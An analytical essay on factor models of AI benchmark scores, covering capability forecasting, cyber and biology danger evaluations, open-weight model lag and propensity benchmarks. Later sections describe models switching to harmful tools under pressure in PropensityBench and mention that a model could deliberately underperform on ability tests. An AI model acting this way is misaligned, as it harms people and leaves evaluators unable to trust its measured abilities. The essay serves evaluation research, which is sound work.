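GPT-6 Astra is ahead on the general index but behind in software engineering. Its two specialised scores differ by six points, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year. For a model scoring near a benchmark's midpoint, a six-point difference changes the expected score by about 12 percentage points if the benchmark has WeirdML's slope and 30 if it has ARC-AGI's. Some of these gaps may be noise, because the 90% intervals for leading models on the general index extend about three points either way, and the specialised indexes use fewer benchmarks.

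Separate indexes are a simple way to track several factors, but someone must first decide which benchmarks belong together. The four-axis extension of the index estimates all four axes jointly, but its success in predicting missing scores doesn't show that extrapolating the trend on each axis would give accurate forecasts.

The choice also depends on why scores rise together. In the "deep" world that Epoch AI describes, a one-factor forecast should stay accurate even if developers change their priorities. In the "contingent" world, progress stays broad only while developers have the money and training data to work on everything, and a cut in spending could slow some abilities more than others. A forecaster who thinks the contingent world is more likely should track several factors and use wider intervals for individual benchmarks.

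More factors would not solve every problem with the index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of an ECI point, as they do for IQ. This affects forecasts that extend a straight line through past ECI scores. One could stretch the upper end of the scale and redraw the benchmark curves to match, and the model would fit all past benchmark scores equally well. But the trend would then bend upwards, and extending its most recent part would give a different forecast.

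An index forecast also covers only benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard expected of an employee. A correct forecast of the index therefore doesn't show when models will be able to do such work.

### Abilities that have not yet varied

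Because an ability that no tested model has drops out of the factor model, no choice of k can anticipate it.

Progress on a new, very hard benchmark is difficult to forecast because scores close to zero provide very little information about the benchmark's slope. Suppose the best model, with an ECI of 160, scores 1% and weaker models score close to zero. If the benchmark has the same slope as ARC-AGI, its difficulty is about 182, and the best models, gaining 14 ECI points a year, will reach 50% in about a year and a half. If it has the same slope as WeirdML, its difficulty is about 217, and they will need about four years. Because of this uncertainty about the slope, Ho and colleagues expect their method to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

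Both dates also assume that the benchmark depends on the same general factor as the others. If it needs an ability that no developer has yet trained, its scores could stay near zero while the index keeps rising, then climb quickly once someone finds a way to train it. Adding more factors to the model would not help, because the existing scores contain no information about how that ability will change.

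Ruan and colleagues could predict performance on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly, because some of the weaker models were already slightly better than chance. But before September 2024, no public model in the tables had reasoning training, so an analyst could not have estimated its effect from their scores with any number of factors.

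## Telling dangerous abilities apart from general competence

Developers and governments test AI models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators can judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level from its score alone. To judge whether it is more dangerous than its general competence suggests, they need the residual, which is the difference between its score and the score predicted from the general factor. The number of factors, k, matters only for this second judgment, because only residuals require an ability separate from the general factor.

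### Level and residual

Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), these thresholds are hard to set in cybersecurity because people keep finding new vulnerabilities and patching old ones. An ability that counts as advanced today may be routine for defenders later. Factor analysis can't help developers decide where to set the thresholds.

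Estimates of harm also start from how high a model scores. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits nine kinds of cyberattack into steps and uses an AI model's benchmark scores to estimate how the model would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. A given score implies the same added risk whether the model specializes in hacking or is good at everything.

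A large positive residual may mean that a developer trained a model on hacking, whether or not the developer said so. It is also a sign that a general index will understate the danger from that model. A negative residual can show that an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge worked, because the model should then score worse on questions about pathogens than its other results predict.

### A worked example

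Suppose a cyber test correlates at 0.9 with the general factor and has a reliability of 0.95, so that 5% of the variance in its scores is noise. The general factor accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variance, which leaves 14% for specific ability. Predictions of a model's test score from its general score alone then have a standard error of √(0.14 + 0.05) = 0.44 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is 20 percentage points, the standard error is about 9 points, and one prediction in 20 will be off by more than 17 points.

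A correlation of 0.9 may not be high enough to replace the test with a general index. If a model's predicted score is 0.44 standard deviations below the danger threshold, there is still a 16% chance that its actual score is above the threshold. To reduce that chance to 5%, the evaluator would have to flag a model as dangerous once its predicted score came within 0.72 standard deviations of the threshold. At that distance, 19 out of 20 flagged models would actually be below the threshold. If the general factor rises by 0.6 standard deviations a year, as in the earlier forecasting example, the evaluator would start flagging models about 16 months before the typical model crossed the threshold.

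The index is still good enough for deciding which models need the full test. If a model's predicted score is 1.5 standard deviations below the threshold, the chance that its actual score is above the threshold is less than one in 1,000.

As with the ten invented benchmarks, the correlation would be lower among models of similar strength. If the variance of the general factor were a tenth as large, the correlation would fall from 0.9 to 0.55, although the standard error would still be 0.44. Threshold decisions usually concern the strongest models, which are close together in general ability, so a correlation computed from models of all sizes overstates how well the index works as a substitute.

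The rate of false alarms depends on how much of the 0.19 residual variance is noise. Suppose the evaluator flags any model that scores at least 0.87, or two standard errors, above its prediction. If the residuals are normally distributed, this rule will flag about two models in 100. On average, 74% (0.14/0.19) of a flagged model's gap will reflect a real specific strength, and the rule would almost never flag a model without one.

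A less reliable test could have the same correlation of 0.9 with the general factor. With a reliability of 0.85, the 0.19 of variance that the factor leaves unexplained would consist of 0.15 noise and only 0.04 specific ability. Only 21% of a flagged model's gap would reflect specific ability, and a model with no specific strength would be flagged about once in 80 tests. Evaluators therefore need to know the test's reliability as well as its correlation with the general factor. Error in the general score also lowers the share of the gap that reflects specific ability. A standard error of 0.2 reduces it from 74% to 63% even with the more reliable test.

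### When a cyber factor can appear

Part of the 0.14 of specific ability may be skill at something only this test requires, such as using a particular debugging tool, rather than cyber ability. A single test can't separate the two, because its unique variance includes everything it doesn't share with other benchmarks.

Suppose half of the specific ability, 0.07, is a broad cyber skill that other cyber tests also measure. Suppose also that 100 models are scored on 20 benchmarks, some of which are cyber tests, and that all 20 load 0.9 on the general factor. The table below shows what happens as the number of cyber tests among the 20 rises. The second column applies if the evaluator averages a model's residuals over all the cyber tests, and the last two apply if the correlations are exact.

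| Cyber tests among the 20 | Share of the average gap due to broad cyber skill | Second eigenvalue | Log-likelihood gain from a second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.19 | 0 |
| 3 | 64% | 0.31 | 16 |
| 6 | 78% | 0.43 | 39 |

With one cyber test, there is no second factor to find. With three, a second factor exists, but adding it improves the fit by less than the 44 that BIC requires or the 23 that sBIC requires, so both would select one factor. With six, sBIC detects the second factor and BIC narrowly misses it. Parallel analysis tends to miss a weak factor behind a dominant one. It would need a second eigenvalue above 1, and it doesn't detect the second factor in any row.

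An analyst who already suspects a cyber factor can do better by specifying it in advance. With three cyber tests, this confirmatory model adds only three loadings to the one-factor model, so BIC requires a gain of just 7, and the actual gain is 16. Three is the fewest tests that can determine each loading, because the extra correlation between two tests gives only the product of their loadings.

The sample also has to include models that differ in cyber skill for reasons other than general competence. All of the 0.07 in this example could come from five specialised models out of 100 that score 1.2 standard deviations higher on cyber tests than their general ability predicts. Without those five, the broad cyber skill would have no variance of its own, and k would be one however many cyber tests the table contained. In a search for dangerous abilities, a few unusual models may be what the evaluator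 needs to find, although a factor that depended on two InstructGPT models looked like a weakness in the analysis by Burnell and colleagues discussed earlier.

A finding of k = 1 is therefore not evidence against a separate dangerous ability. The table may have had too few tests of that ability or no specialised models, or the counting rule may have missed the factor. For example, the benchmarks behind the general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) include almost no cybersecurity tests, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. No analysis of those scores could have found a cybersecurity factor.

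### The safetywashing correlations

The best-known measurements of how dangerous-knowledge tests relate to general capability come from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers computed a capabilities score for 26 chat models using the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks, which accounted for 71% of the variance. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each of a range of safety benchmarks. Their main concern was that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

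They measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They inverted its scores so that models with less of this knowledge counted as safer. The first three rows below undo that inversion, so a positive number there means that more capable models have more dangerous knowledge. In the other rows, a positive number means that more capable models do better on the safety benchmark.

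| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge in biology | 0.88 |
| Hazardous knowledge in cybersecurity | 0.86 |
| Hazardous knowledge in chemistry | 0.81 |
| Knowledge of ethical norms | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three methods) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not repeating a user's opinion back (sycophancy) | −0.67 |

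The hazardous-knowledge tests correlate with the first component about as strongly as ordinary benchmarks do. A first component that explains 71% of the variance has a correlation of about √0.71 = 0.84 with a typical benchmark, and the correlations for the three hazardous-knowledge tests are close to that. In 2024, a developer who made a model more capable in general could expect it to know more about weapons too.

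These correlations leave considerable room for separate abilities. Treated as ordinary correlations, they imply standard errors of 0.48 to 0.59, somewhat larger than in the worked example. How much of that error is noise depends on how reliable the tests are. The sample's wide range of model sizes, from half a billion parameters to well over 100 billion for Mixtral 8x22B, raises the correlations. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. The figures are useful as history but a poor guide to how closely cyber or biological abilities follow general competence among the leading models of 2026.

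Ren and colleagues also give an example of designing a test to remove general ability. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's stated probabilities are, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy. It is the sum of the calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. The root-mean-square calibration error, which leaves out the accuracy term, correlated with accuracy at only 0.20. A dangerous-ability test could sometimes remove general ability by comparing each harmful task with a harmless one that needs the same general skills.

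### Cyber ability relative to the general index

For newer models, Epoch AI's Cyber ECI allows a more direct comparison. Epoch AI added 34 cyber benchmarks to the general set and refitted every benchmark's difficulty and slope. It then held these fixed and estimated each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. The result is on the same scale as the general index.

The difference between the two indexes is an estimate of the residual, but it may not reveal a change that affects all models. Epoch AI scales its domain indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they can't show whether a whole domain is progressing faster than general ability. If every developer started training its models on hacking at the same rate, all the models would become more dangerous while the differences stayed about the same. The indexes can still show a sudden jump, or one family of models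 pulling ahead of the others.

A model can receive a domain score from only two benchmarks. If scores were averaged over two cyber tests in the invented table, only 54% of a gap would be due to broad cyber skill, so a difference based on so few is a reason to run more tests.

Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, shows how easily a jump over time can be mistaken for a residual. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an earlier version of the index, with about fifteen cyber benchmarks, and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval three to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (one to five). Both figures compare a model's cyber ability with what was expected at that date. A model that had improved equally at everything would also be ahead of the cyber trend, so the seven months could reflect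 general progress, specific cyber skill or both. Anthropic had reason to be cautious whatever the cause, because the danger depends on the model's level of cyber ability.

The same analysis shows why several tests are needed. Newer tests such as ExploitBench, in which a model develops attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in web browsers, revealed a large gap in hacking ability between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better, partly because some testers had used an early version of it that really was close to GPT-5.5, and partly because many of the first benchmarks were nearly saturated and couldn't show how far apart the two models were.

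A saturated test can also exaggerate how dangerous a model is compared with others. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but was behind both on ExploitBench. Epoch AI had already concluded that CyberGym was essentially saturated, partly because its instructions don't make clear that a model must use one particular vulnerability. GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is therefore weak evidence of exceptional cyber ability. Axios also reports that Chinese labs are fine-tuning open-weight models for cyber tasks. Such models could provide the variation needed to estimate a cyber factor.

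There may also be more than one cyber ability. An attacker needs to find a vulnerability and then build an exploit, a working attack that uses it, and these are different skills. Most of the tests in the June index measured exploit building, so a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities could have an ordinary Cyber ECI. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a large advance in building exploits but was unsure how much better it was at finding vulnerabilities. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

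### The lag of open-weight models

Another way to compare cyber and general ability is to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models in each. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had the Cyber ECI that leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the general lag at about three months (93 days) on 3 December.

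The two figures suggest that open-weight models are weaker at cyber tasks than their general competence implies, which would be a negative residual. But the figures come from different indexes, dates and models. Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, on which the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its weights came out on 4 November, after the cyber estimate, so the cyber lag may since have shrunk. The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day of its release, and the lag grew to 93 days only because 29 more days passed.

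Other estimates put the gap in context. Epoch AI has measured the open-weight lag on its general index, the closest match to the Cyber ECI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the institute's own cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of cyber tasks models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a result for a harmless ability, reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly.

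| Ability | Basis of the estimate | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Cyber ECI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Cyber | AISI's evaluations of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Cyber | Length of tasks, Lyptus Research | 5.7 months |
| General | General ECI, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| General | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI's test, September 2026 | About 7 months |

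On Epoch AI's two indexes, the cyber lag is two to three months longer than the general lag. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 ECI points a year, and at that rate the extra lag equals about two to four points. Epoch AI found that an average lag of four months corresponded to 8 points, which would make the extra lag four to six points. The cyber lag is probably longer than the general one, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the two indexes.

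The extra lag may also have little to do with cyber skill, since open-weight models were just as far behind on furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can prepare models for public benchmarks, deliberately or not, so open-weight models may be further behind on any test their developers haven't prepared them for. One could check this by comparing the lags on private cyber tests with those on private tests of other skills.

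A model that lags by six or seven months can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 may well be weaker at cyber tasks than its general competence predicts (a negative cyber residual) and still be capable enough to be dangerous. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports the level of cyber ability separately for this or a similar reason. CAISI found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly weaker than the best closed US models.

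### Ability and the tendency to misuse it

Tests of ability don't show whether a model would use that ability to do harm, or whether it would refuse a harmful request. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, but refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received. A cyber factor estimated from ability tests would place the three models fairly close together and would not show their difference in refusals.

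*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tried to measure a model's tendency to choose harmful actions while holding ability constant. Each of its 5,874 tasks gives a model two simulated tools that could complete the same job, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning about the harmful tool's consequences. When the model uses the safe tool correctly, the tool returns an error. The test then adds pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of resources or the prospect of more autonomy, and records whether the model switches to the harmful tool. Both tools are equally easy to use, so the choice should depend little on skill.

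Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest propensity score under pressure of the models tested, at 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. Sehwag and colleagues report that propensity was largely unrelated to general capability. If that holds more widely, a general index contains almost no information about propensity, and a score matrix would need several propensity tests before propensity could appear as a separate factor.

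However, the scores depend heavily on details of the test. o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though its function and the warnings were the same. The safe tool also always fails, so a model must either use the harmful tool or leave the job unfinished. A model's score is therefore better evidence of how it behaves in that situation than of a fixed trait. Ability tests can also mislead, because a model that deliberately underperforms will appear less able than it is.

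Some safety benchmarks mix ability and tendency in a single number. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One, AgentHarm, gives an agent harmful tasks and records how much of each it completes. An agent can get a good safety score by refusing or by trying and failing. Of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score. It was also one of the weakest at science questions, and the score alone doesn't show how much of its result came from refusal rather than failure.

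R-Judge, another of the four, tests whether a model can tell if records of agents' actions are unsafe. Its main score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU scores, so it partly measures general competence. The share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU scores. A more basic flaw in the main score is that a model that answered "unsafe" every time would get 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models.

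Wang and colleagues declined to infer a safety factor. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge had seemed less safe on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. Parallel analysis kept no factors.

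The benchmarks may still have something in common despite that result. The analysis had five variables, and the median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. If every pair correlated at that value, the first eigenvalue would be about 1.9, which random data for 18 models can easily produce. The more robust finding is that the benchmarks rank the same models differently, so a good score on one can't substitute for a good score on another.

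The audit did find a link between two tests of similar behaviour. After adjusting for general knowledge, AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with a test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two tests are also too few to estimate how strongly each depends on a shared tendency. A third test of the same behaviour, run on more models, would make that possible.
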